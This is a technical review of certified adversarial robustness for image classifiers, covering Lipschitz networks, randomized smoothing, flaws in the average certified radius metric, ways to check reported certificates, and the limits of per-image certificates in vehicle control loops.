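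Adding generated images to the training data and doubling the network's size raises certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 55.8%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the images. With the same 256-million-parameter network, the images add 11.6 points of certified accuracy and 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Doubling the network's size then adds another 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy.

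BRONet, a different design, also gains from generated images: 5.6 points of clean accuracy and 12.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255, with no change in its size. Trained with these images, the seven older Lipschitz designs that Hu and colleagues list all reach between 52% and 55% certified accuracy at that radius, so the choice among them matters much less than the data.

Capacity has a clearer effect when there are more training images. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by seven points and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, so the network did not gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy.

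The evidence thus supports Mangal and colleagues' narrow claim that standard image datasets don't force a large loss of accuracy at the usual radii. It gives less support to their hope that Lipschitz training will close the gap. Even the best LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy at 108/255 that is 37 points below its clean accuracy, so anyone choosing a method now still faces a trade-off, whatever its cause.

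### Why average certified radius misleads

Many smoothing papers summarise the whole curve in one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can have a high ACR.

A classifier that gives every image the same label can have a higher average certified radius (ACR) than one that is right on every image. In an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1, the constant classifier is right half the time and its vote is always unanimous, while the accurate classifier gets 90% of the votes on each image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 noisy copies of each image (0.565 to 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 to 0.909), but the accurate one has the higher ACR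 with 100 (0.756 to 0.750).

With the usual 100,000 copies, the useless classifier scores about 1.9, and its score grows without limit as more copies are used. The good classifier's score can never exceed 1.28, the radius for an exact 90% vote.

This happens because the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), rises steeply as the vote share p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases the radius by about 0.7σ. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image increases it by about as much, although only the second change corrects a wrong prediction. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the image stays uncertified.

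The use of average certified radius (ACR) as a metric has influenced how training methods are developed. Sun and colleagues compared several newer methods with plain noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, and all of them had a higher ACR but lower vote shares on hard images. At σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.56 for plain noise training, 0.68 for SmoothAdv and 0.76 for CAT-RS, the highest of the group. Plain noise training still classifies more images correctly, and the newer methods certify more images only at larger radii.

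The researchers also used gradient size to measure how strongly each kind of image influences training. An image that the vote already classifies correctly has 0.45 times the influence of one that it doesn't under plain noise training, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

Sun and colleagues tested whether neglect of hard images could explain the progress in ACR. They changed plain noise training to discard hard images partway through, sample easy ones more often, and use the noise that made easy images hardest to classify. This produced the highest ACR then reported on CIFAR-10.

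Of ten papers from leading conferences that customised the network and claimed a new record, seven based the claim on ACR even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set instead. For a given σ, readers can use this distribution to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of noisy copies. A user with a fixed radius in mind needs only the certified accuracy at that radius and the clean accuracy.

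### Which classes smoothing can harm

Smoothing can also move the boundaries between classes, because a majority vote favours whichever class surrounds an image. Suppose a base network labels every image within distance ρ of some point "cat" and everything else "dog". Gaussian noise adds about σ²d to an image's squared distance from that point, where d is the number of values in the image. The smoothed classifier's "cat" region is therefore a smaller ball, with a radius of about

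√(ρ² − σ²d).

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072. If the "cat" region is a ball of radius ρ = 20, smoothing with σ = 0.25 shrinks its radius to 14.4. At σ = 0.5, σ²d is 768, which exceeds ρ² = 400, so the region disappears and the smoothed classifier labels every image "dog", including the one at the centre of the ball. A flat boundary doesn't move, because the noise pushes equal numbers of copies of an image on the boundary to each side.

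Smoothing therefore shrinks the decision regions of compact classes surrounded by others and enlarges those of the surrounding classes. The formula doesn't predict the accuracy of any particular class, because real decision regions are not balls and training on noise can move the base network's boundaries outwards to compensate. But it explains why an acceptable average can hide a class that the smoothed classifier almost never returns. Sun and colleagues describe a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces. A developer should compare clean and certified accuracy for each class before and after smoothing, especially if errors on some classes matter more than others.

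### A procedure for choosing

The following steps use the results above and assume that a norm ball is a suitable perturbation set.

1. Choose the norm and the radius from the change an attacker could make, not from the benchmark's customary values. A larger radius lowers accuracy on every image, so take the smallest one that covers the threat.

2. Decide whether a guarantee with 99.9% confidence is enough. If it is, and the norm is ℓ2, smoothing certifies the most CIFAR-10 images from a radius of about 0.25 upwards. At 0.25, SmoothAdv certifies 81%, while interpolation puts the best LipNeXt network at about 72%. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1 and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%.

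3. If the guarantee must be deterministic, let the norm decide the method. For ℓ2, use a Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt and train it with generated images if the dataset is small. For ℓ∞ at 2/255, use certified training with a small α, followed by a complete verifier. For ℓ∞ at 8/255, SortNet certifies about five points more images than the best ReLU network, with similar clean accuracy.

4. Check how much computation is available for each image. A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass, and interval bounds on an IBP-trained network need about two. Smoothing needs thousands of passes, and branch and bound may take minutes. If the system must certify images as they arrive and the threat is ℓ∞ 2/255, train with IBP instead of MTL-IBP.

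5. If retraining the classifier isn't possible, use denoised smoothing. The other two families almost always need a network trained for the purpose. If the threat is ℓ∞ 8/255, denoised smoothing certifies too few images to be useful, and retraining is the only realistic option.

6. Tune σ, α or the training radius on images outside the test set, and judge each setting by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at the required radius. When two settings are close, compare their accuracy on the weakest class.

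## Checking that a reported certificate holds

A published certified accuracy can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. The count may leave out hard images, a rounding error may make a failed proof appear to succeed, or the network may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The checks below start with those that need only the published tables.

### Which images count

Certified accuracy is a percentage of all test images, so dividing by only the correctly classified ones would inflate it. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, this would raise the MTL-IBP network's figure from 64.4% to 81.7%.

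The denominator of certified accuracy has to include abstentions and timeouts. Cohen and colleagues count an image only if the smoothing procedure returns the right label with a large enough radius, so an abstention counts as a failure. Suppose a procedure abstains on 1,200 of 10,000 images and certifies 5,700. The certified accuracy is 57.0%, but leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 64.8%. An image is also uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it, even if no attack succeeds.

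The number of test images limits how precisely certified accuracy can be estimated. Cohen and colleagues ran certification on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. Hoeffding's inequality gives the ImageNet figures a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.1 percentage points.

Figures reported together may also describe different classifiers. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues shows results for the best noise level at each radius. On ImageNet, it lists 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy is 67% for the first classifier and 57% for the second, so the 67% should not be combined with the 37%. The 67% is also slightly higher than a deployed system might reach. With 100 noisy copies per prediction instead of 100,000, the σ = 0.25 classifier was right on 65% of images.

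Finally, choosing settings on the test set inflates the reported certified accuracy. Suppose developers try 20 equally good settings, each with a true certified accuracy of 60%, and report the best test result. If the errors are independent, that result will on average be about 0.9 points too high with 10,000 test images and about 4 points too high with 500. The real bias is usually smaller, because networks trained in similar ways tend to fail on the same images. Still, a lead of half a point is weak evidence of a better method if the developers tuned it on the test set.

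### The statistics of sampled certificates

Smoothing certificates usually have a failure probability of α = 0.001 per image, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most 10. If the noise is independent from image to image, the chance that more than 21 are false is below 0.1%. So if the reported certified accuracy on those images is 57.00%, the smoothed classifier is, with 99.9% confidence, correct and robust on at least 56.79% of them.

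That is precise enough for comparing methods. Claiming that every certificate in the set is true requires a smaller α, because the chance of at least one false certificate among 10,000 images can be as high as 10,000α. Keeping this chance at or below 0.001 requires α = 10⁻⁷. The table shows the effect on the radius for σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies.

| α per image | Expected false certificates in 10,000 | Radius with 99% of the votes | Largest possible radius |
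|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | at most 10 | 0.573 | 0.953 |
| 10⁻⁵ | at most 0.1 | 0.569 | 0.921 |
| 10⁻⁷ | at most 0.001 | 0.566 | 0.899 |

The stronger guarantee reduces the radius by about 1% when 99% of the votes agree, and by about 6% when all of them do. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

The stated confidence holds for one run per image. At α = 0.001, someone who runs the procedure 100 times on the same image and keeps the largest radius has up to a 10% chance of reporting a false radius.

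A quick way to check any smoothing table is to compare its radii with the largest possible radius, which is 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.91. The row must contain a misprint, probably in the noise level.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round every result to a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can store only even whole numbers, so adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 returns 16,777,216.

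This is enough to break a proof. Suppose a pixel value x ranges from 0.6 to 1, and a network computes its margin in three steps:

1. Add 16,777,216 to x and apply ReLU.
2. Subtract 16,777,216.
3. Subtract 0.5.

In exact arithmetic the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1, so a verifier that works with exact numbers proves the prediction robust. In 32-bit arithmetic the first step loses x completely, so the margin is −0.5 for every input in the range.

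Someone who supplies a network could plant such weights, though ordinary training wouldn't produce them. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that crafted networks can make a leading complete verifier report a robustness far from the real one. The same method can hide a backdoor, a secret input pattern that triggers a label of the attacker's choice. Jia and Rinard showed that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too, by finding inputs on which a complete verifier's claim of robustness was false because of rounding. Such inputs are easiest to find where the smallest margin is barely above zero, since a tiny error can then change its sign.

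Rounding can also enlarge a radius. The linear classifier with margin 2 and weights (3, −4) reaches a margin of zero at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4. Binary formats cannot represent 0.4 exactly, and the 32-bit and 64-bit formats both round it up slightly. The rounded radius therefore includes a point where the guarantee fails. In 2022, Jin and colleagues used such errors to find adversarial examples within certified radii, even for linear classifiers, whose radii have an exact formula.

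A less obvious problem with smoothing is that rounding can make its certificates false. The theorem behind smoothing assumes that the base network's input is exactly the image plus Gaussian noise. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the pattern of rounding depends on the pixel value. A base network can detect this pattern in the last digits of its input, so its votes can change faster than the theorem allows. Voráček and Hein built an example in which standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. They built their networks to exploit the flaw, and there is little reason to expect an ordinary classifier to do so, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base network.

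Each case has a fix. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers state in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report that its bounds stay sound under floating-point arithmetic. The bounds must also cover rounding in the deployed network, which may add numbers in a different order on different hardware. Requiring the margin to exceed a small tolerance instead of zero helps in practice, but it proves robustness only if the tolerance exceeds the largest possible rounding error. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein proposed a sound sampling method that is nearly as fast as the standard one and gave the same certificates on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

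Certificates from Lipschitz networks also need careful checking, since they assume that every layer has a norm of at most 1. If each of 32 layers has a norm of 1.001 instead, the product is about 1.033, and every certified radius is about 3% too large.

Cullen and colleagues point to a precedent in differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding random noise. Work on practical implementations exposed rounding flaws that the theory did not cover. They recommend the field's OpenDP library, whose developers review both code and proofs, as a model for certification software.

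### Bugs in verifiers

A program that implements a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right. In 2025, 19 of NNV's 190 claims of robustness on CIFAR-100 were counted as wrong. Even if the other 171 were correct, the 190 claims would have a combined raw score of −1,140.

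The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools give conflicting results, the one that reported a violation has to supply an input that violates the property. Some tools listed network outputs that differed from those of the reference software, or listed none, so Kaulen and colleagues ignored the listed outputs and ran each input through the reference software themselves. NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place under an alternative scoring scheme.

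This procedure catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points, so a buggy tool can appear to solve hard cases that no other tool solves.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark introduced in 2024, tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. Each network is trained to give a wrong answer at a chosen point inside the perturbation set, and to resist the attacks that would normally find such points. Any verifier that reports one of these cases as robust must therefore contain an error, even if no attack can find the counterexample. The test cases vary in network architecture, activation function, input size and radius. They exposed real bugs in leading verifiers, as well as bugs that the benchmark's designers had inserted on purpose. Passing the benchmark doesn't prove a verifier correct, because a bug may affect only operations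 that the test networks don't use.

### Three certified accuracy claims from 2026

An unusually high certified accuracy is a reason to look for an assumption in the proof. Lin and colleagues report 75.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 using Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which replaces the noisy votes with an approximation. SmoothAdv reached about 40% at the same radius.

Their own results contradict the claim. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires the top class to get at least 97.7% of the votes. When they counted real votes for a network that was also trained without noise, 0.0% of the test images were classified correctly and met this requirement, and only 8.4% received a correct certificate of any radius. The approximation predicts near-unanimous correct votes for three quarters of the images.

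The paper's theorem bounds the error of replacing Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution, but not the error of the linear approximation that makes the scores Gaussian. The bound also includes an unspecified constant that the reported radius leaves out. The radius is therefore an estimate of robustness, and it appears to be a poor one in this case.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, report 84.5% at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 60.2% at 0.5. Their classifier, GENELLIPS, works in three steps:

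1. A pretrained encoder turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation. The researchers fine-tune the encoder so that each class forms an approximately Gaussian cloud.
2. They fit a Gaussian to each class and choose the class with the highest score. The score depends on the distance to the centre of the cloud, the cloud's shape and the frequency of the class.
3. They compute a radius in the latent space and use the encoder's Lipschitz constant to convert it into a radius for the image.

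The radius in the latent space is sound whether or not the clouds are Gaussian, because the scores are quadratic functions and the formula bounds how fast their difference can fall. Converting it to a radius in the image space is the weak step, because this uses CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and estimates the Lipschitz constant (the steepest slope) from the largest ones. Samples can miss the steepest point, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. If the true constant is twice the estimate, an image reported as certified at 0.5 is certified only at 0.25. The printed formula also multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator by the Lipschitz constant, although both must be multiplied for the radius to be valid. This may be a misprint.

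The paper's general guarantee depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the real latent distribution differs from the fitted one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 can lower it by up to 10 percentage points, and one of 0.5 by up to 50. The guarantee applies to average accuracy, not to any single image, and using it requires a reliable upper bound on ε. A proven Lipschitz bound would make the individual certificates valid, but for a large pretrained encoder it would probably be too loose to certify useful radii.

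*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains. Its network, HyCAS, adds random noise inside layers whose norm is meant to be at most 1. The reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25 is 36.5%, compared with 30.9% for the best earlier method tested at that noise level. The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it has a gap.

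Each HyCAS block can multiply distances by up to 2. The paper concludes that any stack of these blocks also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, but constants multiply from block to block, so the bound for ten blocks is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For example, if each block adds to its input a random fraction of that input, averaging one half, ten blocks multiply the signal by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, on average, far more than the claimed limit of 2. The paper's certified radius is the gap between the top two scores, divided by 4. With the correct bound for ten blocks, the radius would be 512 times smaller.

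The layers may not have norm 1 either. HyCAS estimates the norm of its random filters with two steps of the power method and averages the results over a batch. The power method approaches the true norm from below, so dividing by the estimate can leave a norm above 1.

The smoothing theorem can't account for the radii reported for HyCAS. Its reported certified accuracy is 8.5% at a radius of 2.0, which is 8σ for σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius by votes would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous samples per image. If the radii come from the Lipschitz bound instead, the error in that bound carries over to them.

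The comparison with plain smoothing is also doubtful. For plain smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Dhar and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 36.8% at radius 0.5 and zero at 1.0, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at 1.0. For σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues list 48.7% at radius 0.25, close to the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported at 0.5. The radii in the newer table seem to be half what they should be. If so, HyCAS's 41.1% at radius 1.0 is about 4 points better than plain smoothing, rather than 41 points better.

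### Attacking certified images

Anyone with access to the classifier can test a certificate by searching within the certified radius of an image for an altered version that gets a different label. One such version refutes a deterministic certificate. The tester has to confirm that the altered image lies within the radius, that its pixel values are valid, and that the deployed network returns a different label. The size of the change must be computed with exact or carefully rounded arithmetic, because a small rounding error could change whether the image counts as within the radius.

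To refute a smoothing certificate, an attack has to change the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so a few copies with the wrong label are not enough. The tester has to sample enough copies to show with high confidence that another class now gets the most votes. Even then, one false certificate among 10,000 is consistent with a failure probability of α = 0.001, though a hundred would point to an error in the method or the code.

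An attack that succeeds outside the certified ball doesn't contradict the certificate, but it does limit how large any certificate for that image could be. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at several multiples of its certified radius to see how conservative the radii were.

A failed attack can't confirm a certificate, because it may have missed a counterexample by starting in the wrong place or following misleading gradients. SoundnessBench contains networks trained so that attacks fail even though a counterexample exists. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence, and how much it counts depends on how often the same attack finds known counterexamples.

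If GENELLIPS's Lipschitz estimates are too low, an attack that targets the directions in which the encoder's output changes fastest may find adversarial examples inside the reported radii. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's predicted vote share can be checked without an attack, by counting the real votes on an unaltered image.

### What a certificate tells a user

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a valid certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has altered the input. If an attacker has already changed the predicted label, the certificate may only guarantee a minimum distance to an image that the classifier gets right.

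The same linear classifier shows how this happens. If an attacker changes the input by (−0.6, 0.8), a change of length 1, the margin falls from 2 to −3. The classifier then predicts the other class with a certified radius of 3/5 = 0.6, larger than the original 0.4. Cullen and colleagues note that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because such inputs often lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support.

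The simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would certify every image at a radius of about 0.17. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time. Certified accuracy would expose the problem, but a user of the deployed system has no true labels and sees only a certificate on every image.

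A user can act on a certificate if they know that every possible attack is smaller than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under such a bound, so their conclusion that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate is too strong in that case. But the user has to get the bound from knowledge of the system, such as who can edit the image files, because the certificate can't show that an attacker stayed within it.

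They warn that an attacker can use a published radius to decide where to start searching, and cite their own 2024 work on attacks that do this. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The argument is a better reason to keep radii secret than to do without them. A radius gives a distance but no direction, and an attacker who has a copy of the network can often compute it anyway. Knowing the radii could still help an attacker choose among many images, since those with small certificates or none are the most promising targets. A valid radius rules out adversarial examples within it whether or not it is published.

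Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to their argument. The first is that a partial guarantee is better than none. They agree that this is true of the model, but still expect users to neglect other protections. The second is that certification is still a research subject for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that people who don't understand those limits also take part in deployment decisions, and that researchers should state the threat model and perturbation size with every claim. Both replies depend on how people respond to certificates, which the paper does not measure. Cullen and colleagues point to studies of how users understand privacy guarantees as a model for the research still needed on certification.

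## Why a classifier's certificate does not carry over to a control loop

A certificate covers one image. A camera on a moving vehicle delivers dozens of images a second, and the vehicle's response to each one changes what the next one shows. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe such a system with a single equation,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e))).

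Here x_t is the vehicle's state at step t, such as its position, heading and speed, and e is the environment, including light and weather. The perception module h, which consists of the camera and the network, estimates the quantities that matter for driving. The controller g turns this estimate into a steering or braking command. The plant f is the vehicle, which responds to the command and moves to its next state.

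A classifier's certificate guarantees that all images close to a fixed image get the same label. A safety claim for this loop is about the state x_t rather than images. It requires x_t to lie in the safe set at every step t, for every allowed starting state and environment.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied how a vision-based controller can fail on a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller steers to reduce both. The aircraft is unsafe once it is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

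### A stable output can be wrong

The taxiing controller needs two numbers, not a label. Let h(y) be the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline for a clean image y, h(y′) its estimate for an altered image y′, and d the true distance. The error on the altered image is then

h(y′) − d = [h(y′) − h(y)] + [h(y) − d].

A robustness certificate for the estimate would bound the effect of the alteration (the first bracket) but not the error the network makes without any attack (the second).

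That second error took the aircraft off the runway in one of Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations. From a starting point 110 metres along the runway, the network treated a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the controller steered towards it. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. Small pixel changes might not have changed the faulty estimate, so a verifier could have certified every frame of the failed run.

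Dividing the steering range into classes makes a label certificate possible, but if each class is 5° wide, even the correct class leaves an error of up to 2.5°. At 30 km/h, a car whose direction is off by 2.5° moves about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. Narrower classes reduce this error, but neighbouring classes then have similar scores, so the margins and certified radii shrink.

### The loop chooses its own images

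Certified accuracy is an average over a fixed set of test images. In a control loop, the network's errors affect which images it receives next, and they can lead the vehicle to places that the test set hardly covers.

Chakraborty and Bansal found unusually large errors when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was then in view. Recordings of good taxiing contain few such images. If they make up 1% of a test set and the network fails on all of them, certified accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But an aircraft that drifts into this region may get a bad estimate on every frame until it leaves the runway. Such regions can be small enough for ordinary testing to miss. A random search needed an average of 145 simulated runs to find the runway-marking failure.

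The network is needed because the true distance from the centreline isn't available in operation. Without that true label, the system can't check whether a stable estimate is correct.

### Neighbouring frames are far apart in pixel space

Certificates computed before deployment usually don't cover the frames a vehicle's camera captures later, because even consecutive frames that look similar usually aren't close in the norms that certificates use.

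If a vehicle's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the vehicle 2 centimetres sideways shifts an object 20 metres ahead by one pixel in the image. Suppose a white line on dark asphalt crosses 100 rows of the image and is 0.6 brighter than the asphalt on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-pixel shift changes one pixel at each edge of the line in every row, so 200 pixels, or 600 colour values, change by 0.6. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 153/255 and an ℓ2 size of about 14.7.

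For smaller movements, the image changes roughly in proportion to the distance. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 would therefore cover a movement of about 1 millimetre to either side, and an ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 about 0.7 millimetres. With the ℓ∞ certificate, a lane 3 metres wide would need about 1,500 certified images for each position along the road, each heading and each kind of light. Certifying every frame as it arrives avoids this problem, but each certificate then covers only tampering with that one frame.

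*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy of itself. No copy was close enough to its original to fall within the usual ℓp perturbation sets, although a person would give both pictures the same label. Geometric certificates cover this kind of change, but only to a stored image.

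*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) tested this more directly with video frames. People removed any neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different, and a frame then counted as correct only if the classifier also got all the remaining neighbours right.

| Classifier | Single frames | With neighbouring frames | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
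| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on adversarial examples | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 |

The adversarially trained network lost slightly fewer points of accuracy than the others, but it started lower, so it lost the largest share of its correct frames, about a quarter. Although this network had no certificate, the result gives little reason to expect that robustness to small pixel changes will carry over to small movements.

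A change in light can alter pixel values greatly, and it can either prevent a failure or cause one. At night, the simulated aircraft taxied safely past the marking that had misled the network in the morning, because the marking was too dark to see. But when the aircraft started near the left edge, 190 metres along the runway, it left the runway at night because the centreline was too dark, though it had completed the same route in the morning.

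Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that distances between images or sensor readings may mean little for control. A change in lighting may alter every pixel, but a network can learn to handle it if the change is roughly uniform. Their contrasting example is a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, a laser range sensor. An earlier project had verified the car's controllers in simulation, but the real car crashed. Reflective surfaces deflected some of the laser beams, so the scan showed gaps where there were walls. Covering those surfaces greatly reduced crashes. Waite and colleagues therefore judge a model of sensor noise by its effect on the vehicle's estimates and commands, not by how closely its raw readings match real ones.

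### Errors persist and feed back

An error that is harmless on one frame can become dangerous if it continues. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They generated 90 driving scenarios in a simulator and tested each network in two ways. In the isolated test, the network received images from a car on the correct path, and it passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In the loop test, the network steered the car itself, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

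| Network | Passed alone, failed in the loop | Failed alone, passed in the loop | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 49 |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 33 |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 36 |

Between 75% and 80% of the scenarios that a network passed in isolation failed when it drove the car. In one of them, the steering error was below 1° on every image, but the small errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Two scenarios failed in isolation but passed when the network drove. Both were borderline cases on short roads, and Ul Haq and colleagues think they would also have failed on a longer road.

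They also looked for conditions, such as the type of road or weather, under which the isolated test would reliably predict the loop test. The two tests agreed with a probability of at most 71% under any condition they found. The networks failed at least 80% of the scenarios when driving, so better networks might show less disagreement. The tests measured accuracy rather than certified robustness, but a certificate that allowed an error of 1° on each frame would still have allowed the 1.5-metre departure.

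How much damage an error does depends on the controller and the vehicle. Let x be the distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose that without steering it grows by 20% at each step. The controller steers against the estimated distance with strength k, and the estimate has an error e of at most 0.1:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −k(x + e) and |e| ≤ 0.1.

Substituting u gives

x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x − ke.

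If |x| is at most B now, then at the next step it is at most |1.2 − k|B + 0.1k. The system therefore stays within B forever if this is no larger than B. As long as |1.2 − k| is below 1, the smallest such B is

B = 0.1k / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

| k | Next state | Guaranteed bound on \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5x − 0.7e | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.9x − 0.3e | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | x − 0.2e | none |

The network's error bound is the same in all three rows. If the lane allows a deviation of 0.2, the first controller is safe and the second is not, but no one could tell this from the network alone. Steering harder lowers the bound on the deviation only up to k = 1.2, where it reaches its minimum of 0.12. At k = 2.2 the controller overcorrects so strongly that there is again no bound.

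These bounds are tight, because a constant error of −0.1 pushes x all the way to them. With k = 0.2, the same constant error adds 0.02 at every step, so at 30 frames a second the deviation reaches 18 after half a minute. If the error had a random sign on each frame, the typical deviation after half a minute would be only about 0.6. With k = 0.3, random signs would give a typical deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.30. But the signs of camera errors are rarely random from frame to frame. A misleading runway marking, for example, stays in view for many frames and pushes the estimate in the same direction each time.

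### Certificates at thirty frames a second

When every frame is certified in operation, false certificates can accumulate quickly. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute. If each smoothing certificate may be false with probability α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is up to 1.8 a minute, or 108 an hour. To keep the expected number below 0.001 in an hour of driving, α has to be about 10⁻⁸. With 100,000 noisy copies per frame, reducing α to this level lowers the largest possible certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ.

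Computation is the real obstacle. At 100,000 network passes per frame, the system would need 3 million passes a second, which would take more than 3,600 A100 graphics cards at the speed of Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier. Using only 100 copies per frame would still take about four cards and would limit the radius to about 1.5σ. Lipschitz networks avoid both the heavy computation and this limit on the radius.

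A system that certifies each frame also needs a way to respond when the check fails. The prediction on an uncertified frame may still be correct and robust. If a vehicle's system processed 30 frames a second and matched the 57% certified accuracy that smoothing reached on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about 13 frames a second would lack a correct certified label. Braking for each of them would make the car unusable, and ignoring them all would make the certificates useless, so the rule for combining frames needs its own safety argument.

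### A loop can absorb errors

Many perception errors have no effect on safety. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, 2023) tested published attacks that put printed patterns on a stop sign to make a detector miss it. They filmed the altered signs from a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector still found the sign. They then reproduced these detection rates in a driving simulator with a complete system for tracking, planning and control.

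The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective one hid it in 71%. But none of them made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The attacks worked mostly at distances where the car didn't yet need to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The car covers that stretch in 0.37 seconds, or 11 frames at 30 frames a second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 11 would be less than one in a hundred billion. The tracker also retains a sign after the detector has found it, so a few later misses don't matter.

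The simulation treated misses as independent, dropping detections at random at the measured rate. Real misses may come in long runs, for example when glare covers the sign, and a tracker works less well on those. The protection also disappeared against attacks designed around the car's braking distance and the size of the sign at the distances that matter, which raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

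*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found something similar in a probabilistic model of accidents at junctions. Failures of the driving policy accounted for most of the risk, and failures of perception made little difference. That result depends on the model's assumption that perception seldom fails. Accidents caused by late detection are rarer still because they also require the driving policy to fail at the same moment.

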